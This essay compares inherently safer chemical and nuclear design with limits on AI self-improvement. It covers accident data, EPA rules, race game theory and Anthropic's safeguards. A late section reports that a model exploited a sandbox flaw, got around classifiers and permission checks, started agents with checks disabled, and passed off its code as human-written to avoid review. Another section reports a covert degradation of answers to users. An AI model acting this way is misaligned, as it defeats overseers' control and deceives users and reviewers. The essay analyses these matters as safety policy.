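A plant that replaces a large storage tank with a small one may no longer have room for a full rail car's load, and may have to take deliveries by truck instead. A rail car holds about ten times as much as a truck, so 20 deliveries a year would become 200. If every journey is equally likely to end in a spill, spills in transit become ten times as common, although each can be only a tenth as large. Emergency crews along the route are also less prepared for a spill than those at the plant. The National Research Council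 points out that a plant has leak detectors and staff who know its few chemicals well, whereas hundreds of chemicals may pass through a town on the route. Limits on one AI company could likewise move research to companies that are less prepared to control it, if demand for better models stayed the same.

Dividing a stock can have a similar effect inside the plant. A training course by Sandia National Laboratories (2012) gives the example of replacing one large gas cylinder with many small ones. The worst possible leak is smaller, but workers have to connect and disconnect cylinders more often, and each connection can go wrong.

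With refrigerants, the new hazard took decades to appear. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which is toxic and flammable, or sulfur dioxide, which is toxic and corrosive. In the 1930s manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which removed these dangers from people's kitchens, but scientists later discovered that CFCs damage the ozone layer. *Inherently Safer Design* (Hendershot, 2004) describes one alternative to CFCs. Some home refrigerators now use isobutane, which is flammable, but their designers minimized this old hazard by using as little as 120 grams of it.

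Even a very successful redesign can include a choice of this kind. Sandia's course describes a phosgene plant in Portugal that Dow Chemical bought and rebuilt. Dow reduced the largest single stock from 50 metric tons to one, and leaks became much rarer and smaller. It also stopped using water and steam directly for heating and cooling, because water was getting into the process and corroding the equipment. One of the replacement fluids was Freon 114, a CFC.

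Oil refineries choose between hydrofluoric acid and sulfuric acid for alkylation, a process that turns light gases into a component of petrol. Hydrofluoric acid is very toxic and evaporates easily, so a leak can form a cloud that drifts into a town. Sulfuric acid evaporates far less, which makes it inherently safer with respect to toxic clouds. But alkylation uses up much more of it, so refineries have to bring in fresh acid and send the spent acid away for treatment. Making sulfuric acid is also hazardous. In August 1993, between four and eight tons of sulfur trioxide, which is used to make the acid, escaped in Contra Costa County, California, and formed an acid cloud. More than 20,000 people sought medical attention.

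### The case for controlling a hazard

Some engineers think a refinery can reasonably keep the more dangerous acid. *IST Trade-Offs* (2010), a chemical engineering conference paper, argues that good safeguards can reduce the risk of a more hazardous option to that of the inherently safer one, or below it. The more hazardous option may cost more and need more oversight, but its benefits may still make it worthwhile.

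Both this paper and Sandia's course compare flying with driving. An airliner flies about 10 kilometres up at 970 km/h. At that height and speed, each kilogram of passenger has about 350 times as much potential and kinetic energy as it would in a car at 100 km/h. The car is inherently safer with respect to that energy, and it can stop at the side of the road if the engine fails. Yet a passenger is much less likely to die on a commercial flight than on a drive of the same length. Airlines achieve this with trained crews, maintenance, air traffic control and backup systems, most of which are add-on safeguards.

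The same can be true of a chemical plant. Suppose one design holds 50 tons of a toxic gas and has safeguards that fail once in a million years. Another holds one ton but leaks once in a thousand years. If each accident releases everything, the first design loses an average of 0.1 pounds of gas a year and the second loses 2 pounds. Anyone who cares only about the average should choose the first. Moore (2003), who runs a consultancy that advises companies on process safety, takes this view of regulation in *The Regulation of Inherent Safety*, arguing that the goal is to reduce risk, whether or not a company does it by removing the hazard.

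The weak point is the figure of one failure in a million years. If the safeguards instead fail once in 10,000 years, the first design loses 10 pounds a year on average, five times as much as the second. The National Research Council believes such underestimates are common, because safety calculations often leave out human mistakes and shared causes of failure. It thinks the errors may be large enough that companies choose safeguards where an inherently safer design would have been much safer at a reasonable cost.

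Safeguards also have to work against accidents that nobody expected. Hendershot describes a plant where workers had followed the same procedure for more than 20 years, leaving a heated pipe full of waste liquid after each transfer. One weekend a faulty controller overheated the pipe, and it burst. The building was empty, so no one was hurt. Laboratory tests showed that the waste could decompose violently when it contained enough water, a reaction nobody had known about.

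An inherently safer design can't remove a hazard its designers don't know about either, but keeping only a small stock of hazardous material limits the damage from any cause. Once the company understood the reaction, it kept water out of the equipment wherever it could. This meant throwing away some liquids it had previously recycled, which created a little more waste but reduced the risk of explosion.

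Safeguards can themselves cause harm. Early car air bags killed some children and small adults in collisions that probably wouldn't have seriously injured them otherwise. Manufacturers later made the bags inflate less forcefully, which they could do because enough collisions had occurred to reveal the problem. Airlines have improved their safeguards in a similar way over many millions of flights.

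Large chemical accidents are too rare for engineers to measure their probability directly, so they have to estimate it from models. Likewise, an AI company can measure how often its monitors miss small faults, but it cannot measure how often they would miss runaway self-improvement if the first failure would be a disaster.

This uncertainty helps explain why plants and their neighbours disagree. During the lawsuit over Institute, a court-appointed expert examined two ways MIC might escape, a small leak and deliberate sabotage, and judged the risk "very low". The Council observes that residents often care about the worst accident, while plant staff point to its low estimated probability. A better probability estimate would not settle that disagreement, because the worst accident would be just as large.

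### Do laws that require the approach reduce accidents?

Contra Costa County, on San Francisco Bay, has four oil refineries and many smaller chemical plants. In the 1990s they had about one major accident a year. In response, the county passed an Industrial Safety Ordinance that took effect in January 1999, and the city of Richmond adopted its own version two years later. According to *Regulating Inherent Safety* (2007), the county was the first place in the United States to require refineries and chemical plants to review their inherent safety and make changes as a result.

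*Written Testimony of Randall L. Sawyer* (Sawyer, 2010) explains the rules to a US Senate subcommittee. Sawyer ran the county's hazardous materials programs. Companies must consider inherently safer systems when they design a new process or correct a problem found in a hazard review. They must also submit safety plans, look for the root causes of major accidents and study why their staff make mistakes. County engineers audit each site every three years. An audit has 430 questions and can occupy five engineers for four weeks at a refinery.

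The companies made fewer inherently safer changes than the county had hoped. Moore reports that in the first three years, most improvements that followed hazard reviews added or strengthened safeguards. Companies had more success with new processes and with one restart of a unit that processes crude oil. Companies said that rebuilding existing plants was too expensive, and some changes were technically difficult. The county's health department called the reduction of existing hazards "minor if any at all", and one member of the county's governing board proposed letting officials dictate which technology a company uses.

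Moore opposed this, arguing that the people who know a process best should decide and then justify their decision. A law that told AI developers to consider built-in limits might also lead them mostly to add monitors to existing models, because that costs much less than training replacements.

Major accidents nevertheless became much rarer. Sawyer told the Senate in 2010 that regulated sites had not had an accident of the most serious kind since 1999. If such accidents had continued at an average of one a year, the chance of none in ten years would have been about one in 22,000, so luck is a poor explanation.

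The cause of the improvement is much harder to identify. California had tightened its own accident-prevention rules in 1997, and federal rules required plants to submit risk management plans by June 1999. The county's audits and rules on human error began with the ordinance. The largest amounts of very toxic materials that companies handled, excluding sulfuric acid, had already fallen by 46% between 1990 and 1994, but this large-scale minimization happened under an older state law. Most early changes under the ordinance were added safeguards, so the fall in accidents is weak evidence for inherently safer design in particular.

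The good record also ended in August 2012, when a corroded pipe leaked at Chevron's Richmond refinery, which the city's ordinance covered. The leak caught fire, and about 15,000 people sought medical treatment.

New Jersey's Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act also requires hazardous plants to consider inherently safer processes, but its effect on accidents is unclear. It could be a better test than Contra Costa, where the county and city rules together covered only nine sites in 2010. Researchers would need to compare New Jersey's plants with similar ones in a state without the rule, and to keep separate counts of the hazards companies removed and the safeguards they added.

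## Why is built-in safety traded away?

People sometimes give up a safer design even though it works. Nuclear engineers lost a built-in protection by making reactors bigger, and mine owners used a safer lamp to reach more dangerous coal. The US government dropped a rule on safer chemical processes, restored it and now proposes to drop most of it again, partly because nobody can show that it prevents accidents. An AI company with a working limit on self-improvement would face the same pressures, and competition from companies without such a limit.

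### Reactors that outgrew their protection

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops because the fragments of split uranium keep decaying radioactively. This decay heat is about 6% of full power at shutdown and roughly 1.5% an hour later. Neither control rods nor the self-limiting fuel of a TRIGA reactor can turn it off, and if the heat can't escape, the fuel melts.

The heat that a small reactor still produces after shutdown escapes easily. An hour after shutdown, a one-megawatt TRIGA produces about 15 kilowatts, as much as seven or eight electric kettles, and the pool of water around the core absorbs it. But the heat grows with the core's volume, which increases faster than the surface it escapes through. Doubling every dimension of the core produces eight times the heat with only four times the surface.

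| Water-cooled reactor | First ran | Electrical power | Heat at full power | Heat an hour after shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shippingport, Pennsylvania | 1957 | 60 MW | 236 MW | About 3.5 MW |
| Indian Point 2, New York | 1973 | 873 MW | 2,758 MW | About 41 MW |
| Browns Ferry 1, Alabama | 1973 | 1,065 MW | 3,293 MW | About 49 MW |

Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory and was an early advocate of water-cooled reactors, described the consequences in his memoir, *The First Nuclear Era* (1994). Engineers could show that the containment building around a small reactor would hold even if the core lost all its cooling. They couldn't show this for the large reactors of the 1960s, whose molten fuel might break through the containment. Their safety therefore depended on emergency systems that had to deliver water whenever the normal cooling failed. A task force led by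 William Ergen, also of Oak Ridge, reached much the same conclusion for the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1967.

The larger reactors therefore relied on an active safeguard, whereas a small core and a passive barrier had once been enough. In March 1975 a worker at Browns Ferry set fire to some cables while using a candle to look for air leaks, and the fire disabled the emergency cooling systems of Unit 1. Operators kept the core under water with pumps intended for other purposes.

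Electricity companies built larger plants because they wanted cheaper power. By a common rule of thumb, doubling a plant's capacity raises its construction cost by only about half. Each increase in size made commercial sense, and the old protection disappeared as plants grew, although nobody had chosen to remove it. A limit on AI could fail in the same way if it worked only at a small scale, as Scrivens's proven guarantee does so far.

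### A safer lamp in more dangerous mines

Early coal miners worked by naked flames, which could ignite the methane that seeps out of coal. In 1815 the chemist Humphry Davy enclosed the flame in fine wire gauze. Gas can pass through the gauze, but the metal carries away so much heat that the flame inside doesn't ignite the gas outside. The lamp is a passive safeguard that leaves the methane in place, whereas better ventilation reduces the hazard itself.

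A parliamentary committee on mine accidents reported in 1835 that 447 people had died in the mines of Durham and Northumberland in the 18 years before the safety lamp and 538 in the 18 years after. It suggested that deaths rose because the two counties were producing much more coal, owners had used the lamp to open seams so gassy that nobody had worked them before, and some people believed the lamp made the old precautions unnecessary.

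These figures don't prove that the lamp made mining more dangerous. Deaths rose by 20%, so if output rose by more than that, fewer miners died per ton of coal. The count for the earlier period is also probably too low, because newspapers and coroners often ignored mining deaths. The committee's evidence shows more clearly that owners used at least part of the lamp's added safety to reach more coal.

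An AI company could trade away the safety gained from a reliable limit on self-improvement by running more projects. Suppose the limit cuts the chance of a disaster in any one project to a quarter, and the company feels safe enough to run five times as many. The total risk would then be 25% higher than before.

### A rule without proof of benefit

Contra Costa County and New Jersey had required hazardous plants to consider inherently safer designs for years before the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to require it nationally. The EPA calls this kind of review a safer technologies and alternatives analysis. *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), the EPA's latest proposal, recounts the history.

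| Year | What the EPA did |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Required paper mills, refineries and chemical plants to look for safer technologies and assess whether they were practicable |
| 2019 | Dropped the requirement |
| 2024 | Restored it for refineries and chemical plants, and told the riskier ones to adopt at least one safer measure |
| February 2026 | Proposed to exempt existing plants but require the analysis for new processes in any industry |

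Even the 2024 version didn't require any plant to remove a hazard. A riskier plant could comply with a passive measure, or with alarms and procedures that gave as much protection. The EPA is proposing to withdraw requirements that plants have until May 2027 to meet.

Cost is one of the main reasons built-in safety is traded away. The corrected costs of the proposal's provisions on safer technologies add up to about $215 million a year, most of it for installing safer measures. The proposal also gives a figure of $253.2 million, which appears to include a calculation error that the same document corrects elsewhere. Replacing or modifying a single refinery unit that uses hydrofluoric acid can cost $50 million to $900 million.

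The EPA compares these costs with the damage from accidents. It identifies 662 plants that would have to adopt a safer measure. Accidents at such plants cost an average of about $278 million a year between 2014 and 2023. The measures would have to cut that cost by at least 60% to pay for themselves, or by 75% if the cost of the studies is included. The EPA knows of no data suggesting that they would cut it by even half.

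The EPA also argues that existing programmes are working. Reported accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, while the number of registered plants fell only 7%. It warns that a redesign can introduce new hazards, as Union Carbide's switch to MIC did. The EPA would keep the analysis for new processes, citing the National Research Council's view that the best time to make a process safer is early in its design.

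The EPA points out that most accidents with effects outside the plant happened at sites the 2024 measures would not have reached. But according to other figures in the proposal, the 662 plants the measures would have covered were only about 6% of those registered and had 91 of the 335 such accidents, roughly six times the rate elsewhere. Part of that gap exists because a recent accident is one of the criteria for including a plant in the group.

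The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents but can't make rules, had asked the EPA to require inherently safer design for more than a decade. In its comments on the proposal, the CSB (2026) objects that withdrawing the requirements before companies have fully carried them out "eliminates the ability to measure their effectiveness". It wants the EPA to extend the requirements to every industry that has processes in the most strictly regulated class.

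In comments published by the California Attorney General, a group of states and cities argues that a yearly count of accidents is the wrong measure because Congress also wanted to prevent rare disasters. Companies report some accidents late, so the most recent years may look safer than they were. The group also argues that high upfront costs are a reason to require refineries that use hydrofluoric acid to do the analysis, because refineries will rarely pay for a safer process voluntarily. It calculates that the number of processes needing an analysis would fall by 92%, from 4,429 to 350 a year, but this compares all existing processes with one year's new ones.

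Under the proposal, the EPA would deal with existing plants mainly through inspections and enforcement, especially after accidents. The states and cities object that the harm has happened by then. Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Risk Management Programs* (2026) adds that at least 70 plants had more than one reportable accident between 2016 and 2020.

Other counts show accidents rising, while the EPA's shows them falling. SEJ's *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026) cites an analysis that found a 57% rise in accidents that released dangerous chemicals between 2021 and 2025. Gross's *Chemical Accidents Are on the Rise as Trump Proposes Weakening Regulations* (2026) reports an increase of nearly 50% in releases that injured or killed people. These counts cover different years and probably different kinds of accident, so they don't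 refute the EPA's figures, but they make its downward trend a weaker reason to relax the rules.

The EPA took comments on the proposal until 11 May, according to Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Proposed to Revise Its Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). It does not appear to have issued a final rule. The Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda lists the measure as a proposal, and Earthjustice's *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* also described it as one on 24 September.

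### Why a prevented disaster leaves little data

In 2019 the EPA found that accident rates were no lower in places that already had similar rules than in the country as a whole, and concluded that a national rule would probably not work. A few years later it looked again at New Jersey, where the relevant industries had between zero and two accidents a year, and decided that these numbers were too small to support a conclusion either way. It relied instead on case studies, the Chemical Safety Board's views and its own technical judgement. It now cites the lack of data as a reason to withdraw the rule, so the outcome has depended largely on which side had to prove its case.

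Small accident counts can easily mislead. Suppose a state's plants average one accident a year and a new rule has no effect. There is a one-in-eight chance of two or fewer accidents in the next five years, which would look as if the rule had cut accidents by more than half.

The problem is worse for disasters. Suppose a country would have one every 50 years on average, and a rule reduces this to one every 500 years. The chance of a decade without a disaster is 82% without the rule and 98% with it, so ten quiet years are only slight evidence that the rule works. It would take about 150 years without a disaster to be 95% confident, from the record alone, that they had become rarer than one every 50 years.

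Cost estimates have the same weakness. A $20 billion disaster once every 50 years would add $400 million to the average yearly damage, more than doubling the EPA's figure for the 662 plants, but a ten-year record would usually not include it.

Near misses provide some of the missing evidence. In 2015, debris from an explosion at a refinery in Torrance, California, narrowly missed two tanks of hydrofluoric acid. The accident's recorded cost excludes the harm the acid could have caused. The EPA notes that six of the 43 refineries with hydrofluoric acid units account for 89% of the group's accident costs, and tentatively concludes that most of the 43 manage their risks well. But costs could be just as concentrated if all 43 had similar risks and six were unlucky.

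Regulators could also measure hazards instead of accidents. For example, they could check how much acid is in a tank, since nobody can count the disasters that a smaller tank prevents. The EPA proposes to collect data on which safer designs companies consider for new processes and why they reject them. Regulators could use this data to see whether the rule changes designs, long before accident records could show whether it saves lives.

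An AI company that limited self-improvement would know what it had given up but have little evidence that the limit had helped. If nothing went wrong, some employees would conclude that the limit had worked and others that it had never been necessary. The TRIGA's designers avoided this dispute by testing their limit directly, and AI developers could defend a limit more easily if they could do the same.

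### When a rival faces the same choice

The EPA's rule would apply to every American refinery, so none would gain an advantage by ignoring safety. But an AI company that limits its own system bears the whole disadvantage, and its rivals benefit.

Anthropic has told investors that it values the kind of progress that a limit on AI self-improvement would slow. In the company's November 2026 presentation before selling shares, Tom Brown called its discoveries in computing efficiency "a competitive advantage for us that's hard to replicate", according to Willison's transcript. Each discovery multiplies the effect of earlier ones, and Anthropic believes discoveries can come faster as it approaches recursive self-improvement.

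Chevron paid for its thick-walled pipe once, but a developer that limits AI self-improvement falls further behind the longer the limit lasts, because efficiency gains compound. If an unrestricted rival makes one extra discovery every three months, and each raises efficiency 1.2-fold, the rival gets about twice as much out of the same chips after a year and more than four times as much after two.

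Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison quotes, suggested in June that the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier research while everyone else keeps access to it. He was criticising Anthropic, which had planned to hinder outsiders' work on frontier models while continuing its own. Howard argues that under his proposal the frontier would, by definition, stop advancing, but a company in second place could use the best model to build a better one. He opposes slowing AI research, but thinks that if the leading company calls for a slowdown, it should give up its advantage.

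Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, uses game theory to examine whether each of two rival companies should start recursive self-improvement. A company that starts gains a benefit of 1 and does expected damage r to both itself and its rival. If both start, each suffers expected damage of 2r in the basic version. In a second version, self-improvement either ruins everyone or is harmless, whoever starts it, so the expected damage to each is still r if both start. The table gives the payoff to one company.

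| Who starts | r = 1/4 | r = 3/4 | r = 3/2 | r = 3/2, shared danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Only this company | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Only the rival | −0.25 | −0.75 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the basic version, starting changes a company's payoff by 1 − r, whatever the rival does. When r is 1/4, both companies start and both are better off. When r is 3/4, both still start, although both would be better off if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it occurs whenever r is between 1/2 and 1. When r is 3/2, starting harms a company more than it helps it, so neither starts.

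When the danger is shared, two outcomes are stable, one where both companies refrain and one where both start. If the rival refrains, the company should refrain too. But if the rival starts, the company faces the damage anyway and might as well take the benefit. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if they lived there alone, but each may do so because the other does. He suggests that they could have started when their candles were tiny and harmless, much as AI companies got used to racing when their systems were less powerful.

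Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between these two versions. Suppose a second process adds a fraction a of the damage done by the first. A company whose rival has already started a process then gains 1 − ar by starting its own. If r is 3/2, the company should hold back only if a is more than two-thirds.

The analysis depends on what companies believe about r, and they may disagree. A company that believes r is 1/4 will start even if its rival is certain that r is 3/2. In October 2026, at an event run by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which starting would make sense. The suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to ensuring that an AI wouldn't take over much of the universe with space probes. He thinks the members differed so widely because they imagined different outcomes.

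In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to two states considering a pause in developing superintelligence. The paper assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. A pause can serve both states' interests if they think losing control would be bad enough, and it is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller. The temptation to race is greatest when the two are nearly level. In some cases the leader prefers to pause while the state behind it races to catch up. If AI companies behave similarly, a limit adopted only by the leader may not last.

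### What would keep a limit in place

With shared danger, a company needs enough confidence that its rival will keep its own limit. In Conitzer's game, refraining is the better choice if the probability that the rival also refrains is greater than

1 / r

When r is 3/2, a company must be more than 67% confident that its rivals will all refrain. When r is 10, 10% is enough. More competitors make that confidence harder to reach, because any one of them could cause the damage. If a company has four rivals and is 90% confident in each independently, the chance that all four refrain is about 66%, just below the 67% needed when r is 3/2. Conitzer names four newer companies pursuing self-improvement, in addition to the large developers. Inspections could give companies better grounds for confidence in each other.

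In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by starting even if it is confident that its rival will refrain, so a government would have to change the payoffs. When r is 3/4, starting brings a net gain of 1/4 of the benefit, so an expected penalty larger than that would make refraining the better choice. If inspectors caught half of all violations, the fine would have to exceed half of the benefit.

A limit that cost companies less income would also be more stable. Suppose companies could earn most of their income from limited systems, so that removing the limit brought a benefit of only 0.5 instead of 1. When r is 3/4, a company would lose 0.25 by removing the limit, even without a fine. This is a practical reason to develop limits that leave customers' work largely unaffected.

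How quickly a company can remove its limit also matters. If the limit is a rule, managers can cancel it in an afternoon, and rivals may find out only when a better model appears. If removing the limit means training a different model, the company needs time and many chips, which gives inspectors a chance to notice before the company gains anything. Rivals would then have less reason to remove their own limits as a precaution. But this advantage will shrink as training becomes more efficient, because smaller training runs are easier to hide.

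## Are AI developers' present limits built in or added on?

The limits that AI companies now place on AI research are nearly all rules or separate software, which a company can remove without training a different model. The measures in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) include sandboxes, which isolate an agent from other systems, and classifiers, which are AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests or actions. The company also monitors what its models do and reviews their code changes.

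| Tier | Present measures | What would undo them |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | None for skill at AI research | Training a different model |
| Passive | Sandboxes, in part | A flaw in the barrier, or a connection that someone adds |
| Active | Classifiers and monitoring software | Switching them off or getting past them |
| Procedural | Code review, safety policies and waiting periods | A manager's decision, or someone who ignores the rule |

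Sandboxes fit the passive tier only loosely, because most of them are programs that have to refuse each forbidden action.

Anthropic's models have already got around, or tried to get around, several of these measures. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, an outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. Inside the company, monitors caught the model working around classifiers or faulty permission checks, and occasionally starting other agents with permission checks disabled. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, and the model was trying to finish its users' tasks rather than pursue a goal of its own. At that rate, ten million responses could include up to 1,000 such cases. An earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to pass off its code as a person's work to avoid a second review. The same methods could help an agent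 make an unauthorised change to its own scaffold.

### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5 was for a small group of vetted partners that defend important software. The two have the same weights, but Fable has additional safeguards.

Most of these safeguards were visible. For example, when a classifier detected a risky request about cybersecurity or biology, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. Anthropic also limited Fable's help with building frontier language models, but planned to do so without telling users. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the original passage. The limit covered work such as building the systems that pretrain a model, spreading training across many chips and designing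 those chips.

Fable would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful. It listed three methods:

- changing the prompt before the model reads it
- adding steering vectors, which are sets of numbers that shift a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity
- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights and leaves the rest alone

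Anthropic expected the limit to affect 0.03% of traffic, but this was concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, which could be heavily affected. If those organisations made up 0.1% of customers, sent an average number of requests each and accounted for all the affected traffic, about 30% of their requests would get a weakened answer. Organisations that build AI models probably use Claude more than average, so the share would be smaller, but still far above 0.03%.

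The passage was on page 13 of a 319-page system card, in which Anthropic reports its safety tests. Researchers noticed it within hours and protested. The next day the company apologised and promised to make the limit visible (Goldman 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Requests that trigger the classifier now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged biology and cybersecurity requests do. Developers who connect their own software to Fable get a refusal with a reason, and can choose to have another model answer instead.

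### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

In the revised *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic says it worries about speeding up other developers who may build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards, but doesn't know how serious this risk is. Its terms of service already forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and a classifier stops those who try to do so anyway.

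Anthropic hid the limit mostly for speed. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company explained that a visible safeguard takes time to make robust because people can probe it for weaknesses. A hidden safeguard can target a narrower set of requests and block fewer harmless ones, which let Anthropic release Fable sooner.

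Secrecy is a poor basis for a lasting limit. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles is open design, the rule that a safeguard should not depend on attackers' ignorance of how it works. A rival who suspected that Fable was holding back could have given the same task to another model and compared the answers.

The case for some limit on outsiders is stronger. Take again the two companies in the example from Burtsev's model, which have gains of 0.7 from their own improvements and 0.4 from each other's, or 1.1 combined. Suppose the first company cuts what its rival gains from it to 0.2. The combined gain is then

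0.7 + √(0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 0.98

and self-improvement eventually dies out in both companies. But this works only if neither company could sustain self-improvement alone. If the first company's own gain is above 1, restricting its rival doesn't stop the process.

Critics objected to the secrecy, the harm to outside research and the advantage Anthropic kept for itself. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, was among the most forceful. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he calls a model that becomes less intelligent without telling him "categorically misaligned". He asks why Anthropic didn't use a visible classifier, as it did for biology, and suspects the company wanted to protect its lead. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy strengthened the case of people who dismiss AI safety as an excuse for monopoly.

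Hidden limits also make a model's abilities harder to measure. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that critics worried academics would be unable to benchmark the model. If Fable did badly on a test of AI research, an outside researcher could not tell whether it lacked the ability or Anthropic had suppressed it. Outsiders need to know which is true to judge how close AI systems are to improving themselves.

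Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the policy would hinder people applying AI to cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic replies in the revised system card that its classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI research. That depends on how accurate they are, and the company prioritized catching dangerous requests over allowing harmless ones.

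Making the limit visible answered the objection to secrecy but not Jeremy Howard's argument that the leading company should restrict itself first. Anthropic now uses AI in most of its own research, so a limit that applies only to customers does not reduce a large part of the hazard.

A LessWrong post, *claude fable 5 and mythos 5 the system card*, takes Anthropic's side on this point. It argues that a company can legitimately refuse to help its competitors, even for partly commercial reasons, and that the serious mistake was hiding the refusal. Both views can be right, because a company may be entitled to restrict its rivals even if doing so doesn't make AI development much safer.

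### The same weights with and without limits

Fable's limit on AI development fails the CCPS test of being permanent and inseparable. Anthropic can change a prompt back, stop adding a steering vector or turn off a classifier, and the model will be as capable as before. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning comes closest to a built-in limit because it trains weights, but Anthropic still has the original weights. Customers can't remove these limits because they can't access the weights, but anyone with that access could run the model without the limits.

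Anthropic has already shown that it can easily adjust such a limit after release, without building a different model. Fable's biology classifier was at first so sensitive that it sent a user who asked "What is protein?" to the weaker model. In August the company cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). This may well have been a sensible correction, since the classifier still blocks riskier work such as virology.

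The visible limit also slows outside research without stopping it, because Opus 4.8 is a strong model. An Anthropic manager told Goldman that Fable scored 10 to 20 points higher than Opus 4.8. A rival that triggers the classifier loses that difference but can still use Opus 4.8 or another company's model. If the classifier fails, the rival gets all of Fable's ability, so the limit doesn't reduce the worst case.

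Limits on a public model don't affect a model that only the company uses. Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 extensively before its release. One example in the system card is an investigation into a new way of steering a model, the general technique Anthropic had planned to use to weaken Fable's answers. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that by August the company also had an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5.

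Versions 5.1 and 5.2 also each come as one model in two forms. When Anthropic introduced Fable 5.1 in September, it gave biology and cybersecurity as examples of restricted subjects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes the two as the same underlying model and mentions cybersecurity and biology safeguards for Fable.

It is unclear whether Anthropic still limits help with frontier models. Its product page *Claude Fable 5.2* doesn't mention such a limit, and it recommends the model for machine-learning research in which an agent repeatedly measures a result, tries a change and keeps what works. The June limit was never meant to block most research of that kind, so it could still be in place. But an agent would also use this kind of loop to improve its own scaffold.

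### When a model can automate AI research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, also sets a threshold for models that can do much of the company's research. The threshold is reached if models can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also reached if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly have much to do with automated research, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

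Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally grow threefold in a year, so effective compute grows 9-fold. At double the speed, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity is a much lower threshold, because progress depends on more than their work.

METR's central estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, 1.9, is just below this line, which is well within the estimate's margin of error. The comparison is approximate because the policy measures progress against the fastest pace Anthropic sustained without much help from AI, and METR's baseline may differ.

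Anthropic judged in June that Mythos 5 did not meet the threshold, and in September that Mythos 5.1 did not either. On 9 November it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2, but called this assessment uncertain. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the two statements are compatible because the second is based on what Anthropic expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. The policy allows the company to act on a doubling that it either observes or expects.

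Reaching the threshold commits Anthropic to several measures:

- ambitious research projects on protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers
- collecting records of all critical AI development work and using AI to search them for threats
- systematic tests of its models' behaviour, including examination of their internal workings
- an internal team that finds weaknesses in the safeguards better than its paid outside testers do
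- regular public reports on the risks, with review by at least one independent outside expert

These measures may make automated research safer, but none of them removes a model's ability to do it. Better security keeps thieves from getting the weights, but the company can still use them. Searching the records with AI is an active safeguard, and the AI doing the search could share blind spots with the models it checks. The tests and reports are procedural safeguards. Each could give the company a reason to stop, but someone would still have to decide to do so.

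Some reporting may also come late. If Anthropic determines that a model in internal use poses much greater risks from automated research than any it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. If capability were doubling every three months, it would grow by about a quarter in that time.

The policy requires Anthropic to delay development in some circumstances. One is when Anthropic has such a model, or expects one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it believes its lead is no longer significant. The determination in November may satisfy the first condition. The second, clear evidence about competitors, is much harder to satisfy because companies keep their best models secret. Anthropic has also committed to aiming to follow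 its safety recommendations for the whole industry if it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them.

Anthropic's earlier policies were stricter about delays because they did not depend on what competitors did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic has published nine versions of the policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Frequent revision lets the company correct mistakes, but the company can also remove a limit from the policy whenever it wants.

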